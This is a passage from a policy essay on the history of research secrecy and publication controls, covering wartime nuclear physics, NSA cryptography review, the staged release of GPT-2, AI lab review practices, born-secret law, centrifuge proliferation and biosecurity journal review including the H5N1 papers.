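In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested the purest graphite German industry made in quantity. They calculated that carbon itself absorbed far more neutrons than Fermi had found, and Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable. Germany chose heavy water instead and never got enough of it. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

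Later historians doubt this, because the Germans discovered the problem with Bothe's result themselves. A few months after Bothe's experiment, Wilhelm Hanle found that the graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. According to Walker's *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, Hanle told Army Ordnance, the office in charge, which took his finding fully into account when it chose heavy water. Officials thought boron-free graphite would cost too much to produce in large amounts, and a graphite reactor would also have needed much more uranium than a heavy-water one. Germany had meanwhile occupied Norway, where a factory already made heavy water.

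Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. Absorption is measured in millibarns, and a lower figure is better:

| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| German graphite tested by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| American graphite made for the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |
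| Pure carbon, from Bothe's test | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Pure carbon, from Fermi's 1940 test | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Fermi's 1940 figure was close to the correct value, but Park and colleagues think that errors in his experiment produced it, since the commercial graphite he used contained impurities that should have raised the reading. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9. Their eventual success depended mainly on making graphite from an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of any kind. German graphite was unsuitable, as Bothe had concluded, although he was mistaken about carbon itself.

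If Fermi had published in mid-1940, the Germans would have had reason to suspect impurities months before Hanle found them, but they would still have lacked the coke. Withholding the figure probably kept them uncertain for longer, but there is little reason to think it stopped them from building a reactor, let alone a bomb.

Historians also have a broader explanation for the German failure. After the war, the Allies secretly recorded captured German physicists at Farm Hall, a house in England. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* reports that historians generally thought the transcripts confirmed Walker's view that Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, because its officials and scientists believed nobody could build the weapon in time to use it in the war.

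### What the silence gave away

The missing papers also gave the Soviet Union a clue to the secret research. In 1942, Georgy Flerov, a physicist who had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck, was serving as a Red Army lieutenant when he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon. He wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume, according to a short biography, Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

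The Americans had also ignored Flerov's discovery. Igor Golovin, a Soviet physicist, later said this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that an American bomb was under way. His remark is weak evidence of what persuaded Soviet leaders, because it comes third-hand, from the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books quoting a book by the American physicist Herbert York.

The Soviet government had been warned before Flerov's letter. Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. The Wilson Center, which publishes Cold War documents, says that both intelligence reports and Stalin's own scientists prompted the small weapons programme he began in late 1942 or early 1943. Stalin would therefore have learned of the efforts from his spies even if the journals had appeared to publish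 as normal.

Soviet spies also supplied information that the journals left out. In *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, Merkulov (1944), the state security chief, reported to Beria, the secret police chief, that important data on the American project had arrived in 1942 and 1943. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II* argues that Soviet agents obtained information on methods of enriching uranium. Breit's committee could keep a paper out of print, but it had no control over people inside the project who passed on secrets.

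### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

American cryptographers accepted a similar arrangement in peacetime. University researchers began publishing strong encryption methods in the 1970s, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, feared that foreign governments would adopt them. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send the agency their manuscripts before publication. The NSA could ask an author to change or withhold a paper, and the author could refuse. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented and opposed any restraint on research outside government.

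Under the scheme, an author faced no penalty for staying out or ignoring a request, though export rules on cryptography could still apply. An author's consent didn't guarantee secrecy either. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish an encryption paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and the company agreed. But a reviewer gave the paper to the activist John Gilmore, who put it on the internet.

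### The staged release of GPT-2

When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a paper and a small version of the model but held back the larger ones. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November. The company called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the term from computer security.

Critics used the same comparison against OpenAI. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two Brown University master's students who rebuilt the model that summer, told Shevlane and Dafoe that researchers often delay disclosing a software flaw by only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several. But fixing software is much easier than making readers less willing to believe well-written fake text, so the comparison does not show how long OpenAI should have waited.

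Rowan Zellers, who worked on the fake-news generator Grover, argued that defenders need to study an attack to prepare for it. His team also built a detector for Grover's articles and found that if a propagandist used it to filter out the articles it caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. A detector that anyone can download therefore helps the attacker too. The team did not release Grover's larger trained models publicly at first. For several months, researchers had to email to get them.

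Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one in full, he wrote that they did carry dangers, and that researchers needed access to guard against them. He favoured release in both cases, although his arguments relied on opposite views of the risk.

Others doubted OpenAI's motives. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) cite the researcher Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding GPT-2 was either futile or a way to create hype. Whittlestone and Ovadya attributed much of the disagreement to different beliefs about how well restriction works and how soon more dangerous systems would arrive. People who expected such systems soon could support the delay as practice, even if GPT-2 was harmless.

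When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have prevented some misuse, or there may have been little demand for a model whose text often drifted off topic. OpenAI could not distinguish between these explanations, and it would not have seen most of what people did with copies on their own machines. The Brown students faced no penalty for releasing their model.

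### Review in AI laboratories

AI companies now review their own papers before release. Whittlestone and Ovadya quote Google as saying in 2019 that it generally shared its research, but only after reviewing the potential for abuse. Its reviewers considered how the benefits compared with the possible harm, whether the work offered anything new, and what could reduce the risk.

The same procedure can protect a company's commercial lead. Current and former researchers at Google DeepMind told the Financial Times in 2025 that the company had tightened its review and was holding back papers on generative AI for months so that competitors could not benefit. Such a delay also keeps a method from people who would misuse it, but a company protecting its lead has reason to hold back the most valuable papers, which are not necessarily the most dangerous. Whittlestone and Ovadya noted in 2019 that AI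 researchers already left out code, data and models for practical and commercial reasons.

An employee who defies an internal review can lose her job. In late 2020, Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team on the ethics of AI, to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for doing so and left the company within days. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. The paper came out the next year with her name on it. She and her co-authors could publish their critique without Google's help, but an employee who wanted to release a model would need its weights, which the company controls.

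### Recommendations and conference review

Outside the companies, reviewers have less power over authors. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, recommended that researchers discuss possible harms in their papers, that research leaders consider those harms early in a project, and that conferences set up a separate review for high-risk papers. An author who ignores these recommendations faces no penalty unless an employer or a conference adopts them.

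NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has used ethics reviewers since 2020. Ordinary reviewers can flag a paper for them, and the organisers can then ask for changes or reject it. Rejection matters to a student who needs publications to get a job. But it rarely keeps the work from being read, because the author can still post the paper online, and many do so before the conference has reviewed it. Breit could rely on a few editors in 1940 because physicists then depended on journals to reach readers.

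Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested assessing risks at the start of a project, as the boards that approve medical research on human subjects do. A laboratory could then avoid producing a hazardous result. They acknowledged that this is difficult in AI because much of the research develops general abilities with many uses.

### A committee that records its decisions

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* would require the three-person committee that decides whether to withhold work to record who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether redaction or controlled access could reduce it. The committee would then choose a level of disclosure, from full publication to delayed release, and set a date or condition for reconsidering. Any missing element would be a reason to refuse the restriction.

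The members would sign a public log entry that names the categories of material withheld. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a new committee would review it. At least half of that committee would have had no part in the first decision. But a modern Flerov could learn more from the log than from missing papers, because he could see what kind of material to look for and who had worked on it. Vaguer entries would reduce that risk but make the decision harder to challenge.

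Authors currently face no penalty for ignoring the proposal, and following it means extra work that competitors avoid. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that conferences make compliance a condition of acceptance, that funders pay for independent checks, and that regulators write similar requirements into procurement rules. Random checks after publication would make superficial compliance riskier. So far there is little evidence that the code is workable. It comes from a trial scoring of eight published papers, mostly by one person, which tested whether others could apply the code's criteria but not whether the code prevents harm.

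The committee would also meet only when someone proposed to withhold something. It would never hear from an author who failed to notice a hazard, as McMillan and Abelson did in 1940, or who noticed one and chose to publish anyway.

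## Classification and secrecy orders

In the United States, some nuclear knowledge is secret by law from the moment anyone produces it. The law applies even if the author has not noticed the danger, never agreed to a review and does not work for the government. Compulsory secrecy therefore covers people whom voluntary schemes miss, and violators can face prison.

### Restricted data, patents and former officials

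The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called restricted data. It covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing plutonium and enriched uranium, and on using them to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Such data is "born secret", meaning no official has to classify it first. As Mark and Scher point out, this applies to private and academic research as well as the government's own. Passing on restricted data is a crime if the person has reason to believe it will be used to harm the United States or help a foreign country, and the government can ask a court to stop the disclosure beforehand.

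Prosecutions are rare. A trial can confirm that leaked information is accurate or reveal more of it, so agencies often prefer to discipline a leaker quietly. Mark and Scher give the example of Ben-Ami Kadish, an American arrested in 2008 for passing about 150 documents to an Israeli agent. Some contained restricted nuclear data, but prosecutors charged him with espionage instead of using the Atomic Energy Act.

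The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets the Patent Office forbid an applicant to disclose an invention if a defence agency thinks disclosure would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can keep renewing it. Inventors can claim compensation if they comply. The penalties for disobeying can include loss of the patent and up to two years in prison.

Former intelligence officers have a contractual duty of secrecy. Frank Snepp promised the CIA that he would never publish anything about its work without its approval, even after he left. He then published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still made him hand over his earnings from it.

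People willing to give up a patent or royalties can avoid some of these rules. An inventor who never applies for a patent will not receive a secrecy order. Prepublication review works on former officials who submit their manuscripts, and the threat of losing royalties may deter those who write for money from skipping it, but that threat does not affect a leaker who posts documents anonymously. In early 2023, classified assessments of the war in Ukraine circulated in chat rooms on Discord. The FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, who later pleaded guilty. His punishment may deter others, but it could not make the documents secret again.

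### Patent secrecy in the Second World War

The largest use of secrecy orders came in the Second World War, when the Patent Office imposed about 11,200 of them on inventions in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. The economist Daniel Gross, in *Manifold impacts of compulsory invention secrecy*, used these orders to study what happens when a government withholds technical knowledge. From the records of the agencies that advised the office, he identified 8,475 of the secret applications. His comparison group was about 20,000 applications that officials had considered for secrecy but let through. The office lifted most of the orders when the war ended, so he could see how firms behaved before, during and after.

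Firms that had received many secrecy orders in a field were less likely to patent in it again, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was driven mainly by firms outside the wartime research effort, which had no government customer for their secret inventions, and it was smaller for large firms. Secrecy also delayed sales. Chemicals that first appeared in secret patents were less likely to be in DuPont's catalogues until the late 1940s.

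Other inventors also built less on patents that had stayed secret for longer. Patents filed near the end of the war were secret only briefly, while those filed in 1940 could be secret for five years. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), citing an early draft of Gross's paper, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 per cent more citations than those filed in 1940. Gross found no such effect among applications that officials had considered for secrecy orders but not restricted, which suggests that secrecy itself was responsible.

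These results show that secrecy harms people who obey it. They are also evidence against the claim that anyone who wants a finding will get it anyway. The inventors who failed to build on the secret patents were skilled and worked in the same fields, yet many evidently did not find the knowledge elsewhere. A foreign engineer who relied on American publications would have had the same difficulty, unless his government obtained the information through espionage.

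To test whether the policy worked, Gross took new technical words, such as "radar" and "fission", from the titles of secret patents and counted how often they appeared in other patents and in books. Until 1945 they were no more common than new words from ordinary patents. Then their use jumped and stayed high. He concluded that the policy had worked as intended. The abstract of the full paper, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, says only that secrecy appears to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

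The evidence supports only that more careful claim, because word counts in American patents and books don't measure what foreign governments knew. Germany already had its own radar, and Soviet spies were reporting on the bomb. Other restrictions also contributed to the silence. American physicists had already stopped publishing on fission by agreement, and wartime censors discouraged newspapers from mentioning it.

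### The Nth Country Experiment

The Nth Country Experiment, in which young physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory designed a bomb from public sources, directly tested what secrecy about bomb design could keep from a small country. It began in spring 1964 with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. The National Security Archive (2025) describes their rules. They could use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid anything classified. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody would give away an answer through facial expressions. They also needed security clearances, because any design they produced would be classified from the start.

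The physicists could have finished sooner with a uranium weapon like the one dropped on Hiroshima. They chose a plutonium implosion bomb, which squeezes its fuel with shaped explosives, because it was more efficient and a more interesting problem. They had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. The laboratory staged a hypothetical test in April 1967. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who oversaw the project, later told them their bomb would have exploded with a force comparable to that of the Hiroshima bomb. It would have been too big for a missile, but an aircraft or a lorry could have carried it.

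The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, recalls that the experiment's report caused a stir when the government declassified it in 2003, because it seemed to show that weapon design had essentially no secrets left. That reading somewhat overstates the result. Frank did not think that any three physicists could have succeeded, and he put the three in the experiment in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test explosion. The Department of Energy still withholds their bibliography, presumably because a list of the useful public sources would save someone else much of the search.

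Making the plutonium would have been far harder than designing the bomb. The report estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would require several hundred staff and 100 tons of uranium. A government that could pay for this could also find a few good physicists to design the bomb.

The two barriers can be written as a product:

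chance of a bomb = P(getting the material) × P(a working design, given the material)

In an invented example, a state has a 20 per cent chance of getting the material and, if it succeeds, a 95 per cent chance of designing a bomb by itself. If publishing the design raised the second figure to 99 per cent, the state's overall chance would rise only from 19 to 19.8 per cent. A terrorist group has a 0.1 per cent chance of stealing the material and a 10 per cent chance of designing a bomb by itself. If publication raised the second figure to 30 per cent, the group's overall chance would triple, though only from 0.01 to 0.03 per cent. Secrecy about design therefore matters most against someone who can steal the material but lacks the skill to use it. Selden later said that a terrorist group could build a bomb if it had real technical skill and a lot of resources.

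Mark and Scher suggest that the restricted data rules may have succeeded indirectly, since there are no widely publicised reports of a non-state actor having a nuclear weapon. The scarcity of weapons material explains this absence at least as well, because no terrorist group is known to have had enough plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. According to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out how he thought the weapon operated, and his magazine, The Progressive, asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical details. Officials replied that the article contained restricted data and offered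 to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused and said it would publish unless a court stopped it.

US courts presume that such an order, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court left a narrow exception for matters like the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971) it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. This test comes from Stewart's separate opinion, which one other justice joined, and Judge Robert Warren cited it as such in the Progressive case. Mark and Scher attribute it to the Court as a whole.

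The magazine argued that its information was already public and that other countries had it or could get it. Warren disagreed after reading sworn statements from experts on both sides. He found that some of the article's concepts did not appear in the public literature, and that even the published facts took skill to pick out and combine. He thought the article was "probably not" a do-it-yourself guide, because making a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry, but that it could help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys and get the weapon sooner. Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb in 1979, which by his count was twenty-six years after the first American success. This is Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone argument applied to states.

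Warren granted the order, although his findings of fact fell short of the test he applied. He found that publication "could" speed up another country's programme, then concluded that it would cause direct and immediate harm. He reasoned that a later court could correct him if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but that nobody could undo a nuclear war if he wrongly allowed publication. He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, and called the existence of a specific statute a "most vital difference" from the Pentagon Papers case.

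The order applied to the magazine, its staff and its agents, and did not stop a newspaper, the Press Connection, from printing a letter by an amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that covered much of the same ground. The government then dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) on 1 October, and The Progressive published Morland's article in November. Parker (2009) says in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still provides a precedent for decisions about classification. But the appeal ended without a ruling on whether Warren was right, so no other court has to follow his opinion.

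The government got the chance to stop The Progressive because the editors sent the article in for checking, so the rule most heavily restricted the publisher that was most open with officials. The court case also confirmed Morland's account, which he could not have proved himself. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist of the wartime bomb project, swore that the article described the essential design and operation of the weapon, and Warren repeated this in a public opinion. Until then, a foreign weapons designer could not have been sure that a freelance writer had guessed correctly. The order kept the article out of print for about eight months, and there is no way to tell whether it delayed anyone's bomb.

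### How the gas centrifuge spread

Secrecy about producing fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that explodes, should matter more than secrecy about bomb design, because the material is harder to get than a design. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning uranium gas at high speed to separate the rare isotope that bombs need. They use far less power than the older method, gaseous diffusion, and a government can hide a small centrifuge plant.

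The United States tried early to keep centrifuges from spreading. In 1954, when the Allies still controlled West Germany, American officials prevented a German firm from selling three simple machines to Brazil. The Brazilians got them a few years later, after the occupation had ended, according to Burr (2015), who collected the documents. In 1960 the industrial company Union Carbide estimated for the US government how quickly a country could use centrifuges to make bomb material:

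| Type of country | Examples | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | About 5 |
| Some industry | Israel, Brazil | About 6.5 |
| Little industry | Cuba, Egypt | About 8, with help from an industrial country |

That year, the Americans asked Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge research, and all three agreed. John McCone, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that anyone could keep the secret but thought it "worth trying". British experts warned that enough was already public to build inefficient centrifuges that could still make bomb material. Some of the best ideas had come from the Soviet Union, where the captured Austrian scientist Gernot Zippe had solved problems that the wartime American project had not. He later shared his solutions through unclassified research at the University of Virginia. News of the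 negotiations leaked to the press, and the resulting articles made the centrifuge's potential better known around the world.

About fifteen years after the agreement, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge technology from the European programme. The stolen designs alone were not enough, so his organisation had to buy parts and equipment through secret networks. It later supplied Iran and North Korea. The National Security Archive's collection *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* notes that Iran's programme remained largely secret until 2002.

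Theft was the exception, however. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) examines the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and argues that nearly any state could build the basic 1960s machine without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. At least twenty countries had built or acquired the technology, according to an earlier article by Kemp quoted in Wellerstein's *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012). Fourteen of them did so with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview with Kemp, reports that more than a dozen, including Italy and Sweden, developed it independently. Kemp said there that technology had stopped being a barrier in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary engineering caught up with what centrifuges required. Managing a research programme was still difficult,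 which seems to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq.

Secrecy about centrifuges therefore did not permanently stop determined states. It may have delayed some of them, because Pakistan would have had little reason to steal published designs. But the independent programmes suggest that Pakistan might eventually have managed without the theft. Burr notes that experts also dispute whether Khan's help gave Iran a meaningful head start.

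Most countries that could enrich uranium for a bomb never built one. Kemp thinks many saw no serious threat, valued good relations with countries that opposed the spread of nuclear weapons, or accepted the norm against having them. He recommends addressing the reasons governments want the bomb, since controls on technology will not hold forever. His evidence suggests that the small number of nuclear-armed states is a poor measure of how well secrecy worked, because many governments that had the technology chose not to use it for weapons.

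### The proposal to classify AI research

Mark and Scher examined how the US government could classify dangerous AI research on the model of the Atomic Energy Act. Congress would authorise an agency to decide which findings were too dangerous to publish, including findings made outside government. Anyone who published them would face much the same consequences as for disclosing other classified information. The aim would be to keep the methods from malicious actors and rival countries.

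No existing law gives an agency this power. The Supreme Court now requires clear permission from Congress before an agency regulates a matter of major economic or political importance, and AI would certainly qualify. Mark and Scher doubt that the president could rely on the Defense Production Act, because that law is meant to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict publication. Ordinary rulemaking is also slow. It includes two reviews by the White House budget office of up to 90 days each and a public comment period of 30 to 60 days. These steps could take about eight months, not counting the time needed to draft the rule, so Mark and Scher want Congress to grant exemptions.

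Even with a statute, classifying a paper would not by itself stop a newspaper or website from publishing it, just as classification did not stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. The government would have to ask a court for an order, which Mark and Scher call a "classic prior restraint", and show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They think the government could show this only with hard evidence. In the Progressive case, everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. In September 2025, Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI, and they found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even one to human survival.

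Warren's opinion would help the government because he accepted that a publication might be dangerous by speeding up someone else's work, which is how most AI papers would cause harm if they caused any. But the opinion would also hurt the government. Warren was willing to act on the possibility of harm because the weapon was the most destructive in history, and a judge who was unsure whether an AI method was dangerous at all would have less reason to do the same.

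Academic research would have the strongest First Amendment protection. Courts have long held that the amendment's guarantee of free speech protects academic freedom, and researchers write papers and algorithms to explain ideas to one another. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect company research too, though perhaps less strongly because it is commercial. They think model weights probably have no protection, since weights instruct a machine rather than communicate with a person. Part of this argument rests on disputes over export licences for encryption code, in which the courts did not settle how far software counts as speech.

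A classification scheme would be hardest to enforce against the people who publish most freely. Companies already keep many valuable methods secret for commercial reasons, so a ban would change their behaviour less. A professor with a dangerous finding would have the best chance of defeating an order in court, and a researcher abroad could ignore it. The Atomic Energy Act also covers academics, but no appeals court has decided whether its born-secret rule is constitutional when applied to their publications.

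### Nuclear secrets and AI research

Congress could describe restricted data in one sentence because nuclear weapons depend on a few unusual materials and processes. A reviewer who knows the subject can usually tell whether a paper is about making a bomb, although experts can still miss a hazard, as McMillan and Abelson did in 1940 when they published a step towards plutonium. Dangerous AI research is harder to recognise. A training method that makes a model better at finding and repairing software flaws may also make it better at attacking computers, and its effects may appear only when someone uses it in a much larger model. A definition broad enough to include such methods would also cover much of ordinary machine learning, which would give a court more reason to strike it down.

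Nuclear findings are not especially difficult to rediscover, as the Livermore physicists and the independent centrifuge programmes show. The hydrogen bomb seems to have been harder, given how few countries had one in 1979, yet Morland worked out enough of its design to alarm the government. Many AI findings may be even easier to rediscover, because a researcher can test an idea by running a program and try again the same day. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic advances behind two major language models needed only a small cluster of chips, so small groups could rediscover many AI findings. Results that appear only in very large training runs would be better protected.

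A leaked bomb design was not enough to produce a weapon, because building one also took plutonium or enriched uranium. To use a secret AI method, someone needs computing power, which cloud companies rent to the public. Mark and Scher consider the physical barriers for AI significantly lower than for nuclear weapons, and expect them to fall further as chips and methods improve. The most capable models still require large numbers of specialised chips, which can hold back a small group even if it has the method. But anyone who obtains the leaked weights of a trained model needs only enough computing power to run it.

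## Review by journals and funders, and tiered access to hazardous details

American biologists can usually publish without the government's permission, even when they study dangerous pathogens. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* explains that, under a 1985 directive, officials either classify fundamental research or leave scientists free to publish it. Neither option suits a paper that is both valuable and hazardous, so funders, universities and journals have tried to create a middle option by reviewing such work before publication.

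Reviewers look for "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate biology that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) gives an Australian experiment published in 2001 as a prime example. Scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents altered the mousepox virus, and the altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. Some experts feared that the mousepox paper would show others how to make smallpox deadlier.

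In 2003, 32 journal editors, most of them American, agreed to request changes to a paper or reject it if its potential harm outweighed its benefits to society. The same year, a report from the US National Academies named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, including those that would make a vaccine ineffective, help a pathogen spread or enable it to infect new species.

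### From the grant proposal to the journal

The security scholar Elisa Harris (2016) described the American system to a National Academies committee. Funding agencies checked proposals for hazards. A committee at the researcher's institution checked work already funded and drew up a plan to reduce the risks, including those of communicating the results. The agency then had to approve the plan.

These rules applied only to research on 15 pathogens and toxins, and only at institutions that took federal money for the life sciences. A privately funded laboratory could ignore them, and so could a federally funded one working on any other pathogen. The government's advice on communicating hazardous results was optional for everyone.

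A journal is usually the last to review a paper. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the most thorough procedures, used by the American Society for Microbiology, which publishes 16 journals. Software searches each manuscript for worrying phrases and the names of listed pathogens, and people check the manuscript against a set of questions. The editor-in-chief examines anything flagged and may consult a committee, some of whose members have served on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government. *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* also ask authors to identify hazards in their work, according to *Science Editor*.

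An editor can publish a flagged paper unchanged, ask for a fuller account of its benefits and safety measures, add an editorial, ask for details to be removed, or reject the paper. One publisher's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, also allows the publisher to retract or remove a paper after publication, but readers may already have copies.

Harris pointed out that everyone in this chain has a reason to let a paper through. Researchers need publications, and committee members may hesitate to obstruct a colleague who could later obstruct them. Editors dislike restricting science, and funders may be reluctant to limit work they have paid for.

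### How many papers reviewers flag, change and refuse

Reviewers have rarely flagged anything, and the main published counts contain no refusals on security grounds:

| Reviewer | Period | Work examined | Flagged | Refused on security grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals | After the 2003 statement | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | 0 |
| Nature Publishing Group | 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology manuscripts | 28 | 0 |
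| Wellcome Trust, a British funder | To the end of 2006 | Grant applications | 3 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust | 2009 to early 2014 | Grant applications | 2 | 0 |

Gordon and colleagues report that, as of 2023, the microbiology journals had never rejected or redacted a paper over such concerns. The other figures come from Rappert. The Wellcome Trust turned down the last two applications, but because of poor scientific quality. Nature's rate works out to about one flagged manuscript in 2,600, and the microbiology journals' rate to one in 5,300.

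By July 2016, the government had asked the NSABB about only six manuscripts, and journals published all six. Harris knew of only two papers that editors had rejected because they could not settle a security concern with the author. According to Nightingale, in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, both rejections came from one journal, whose editor described them at a meeting in 2008. One paper dealt with evading tests for smallpox and the other with modelling anthrax attacks. The smallpox paper's author refused to make the changes the editor wanted and published it elsewhere.

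Changes to papers are harder to count. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that editors have persuaded authors to remove or modify details on several occasions. But when two papers appeared in 2013 without a toxin's genetic sequence, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues knew of no earlier case of a life sciences journal leaving out data for security reasons (*Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, 2013).

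These low counts could mean that hazardous papers are rare or that reviewers don't recognise them. Harris cites seminars with some 3,000 life scientists between 2004 and 2008, very few of whom had considered how someone might misuse their work. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that only 7.7 per cent of 155 journals surveyed had a written policy on dual-use papers, and that one editor had handled such papers without having heard the term. Rappert found the counts remarkable because the United States had spent billions of dollars more on biodefence after 2001, much of it on the kind of work most likely to cause concern. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how much hazardous research there is, but they show that journal review has kept almost nothing out of print.

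### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team, at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin. At the time, people caught the virus mainly from birds, and it had killed more than half of those known to have been infected.

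Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. Late that year the NSABB advised them to publish their conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the vote was unanimous. The advice had no legal force, but both journals held the papers back, as CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported.

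The board wanted public-health scientists to receive the missing details privately, but nobody had the authority to decide who qualified. One team was Dutch and the journals had readers everywhere, so no single government could easily make that decision. American export rules exempt fundamental research on listed pathogens from licensing only if the scientists publish it, so they might have needed a licence to share the removed details with foreigners. Casadevall and colleagues, some of whom had served on the board, say its members eventually learned that redaction was not feasible and that the journals would have to publish everything or nothing.

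In March 2012 the board reconsidered revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The majority concluded that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly deadly and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation on flu. The minority read Fouchier's data differently and thought the paper could enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted its immediate value, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

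The board's reversal is therefore weak evidence that the original papers were safe to publish. Its members had new information, but they also lacked a workable way to carry out their first recommendation. They asked the government to promptly create a system of controlled access.

The Dutch government then required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. In April 2012 he announced that he would not apply (CIDRAP News, *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*). He could have faced up to six years in prison (Arms Control Law, *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, 2015). He soon applied under protest and had the licence by 27 April. The threat of prosecution was enough to make him comply, even though he believed the law was on his side.

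Fouchier's employer challenged the licence requirement in court. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 because Fouchier already had his licence, leaving nothing to decide. Neither ruling settled whether the government could demand a licence for such a paper. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist, told Arms Control Law that scientists generally assumed the requirement still applied.

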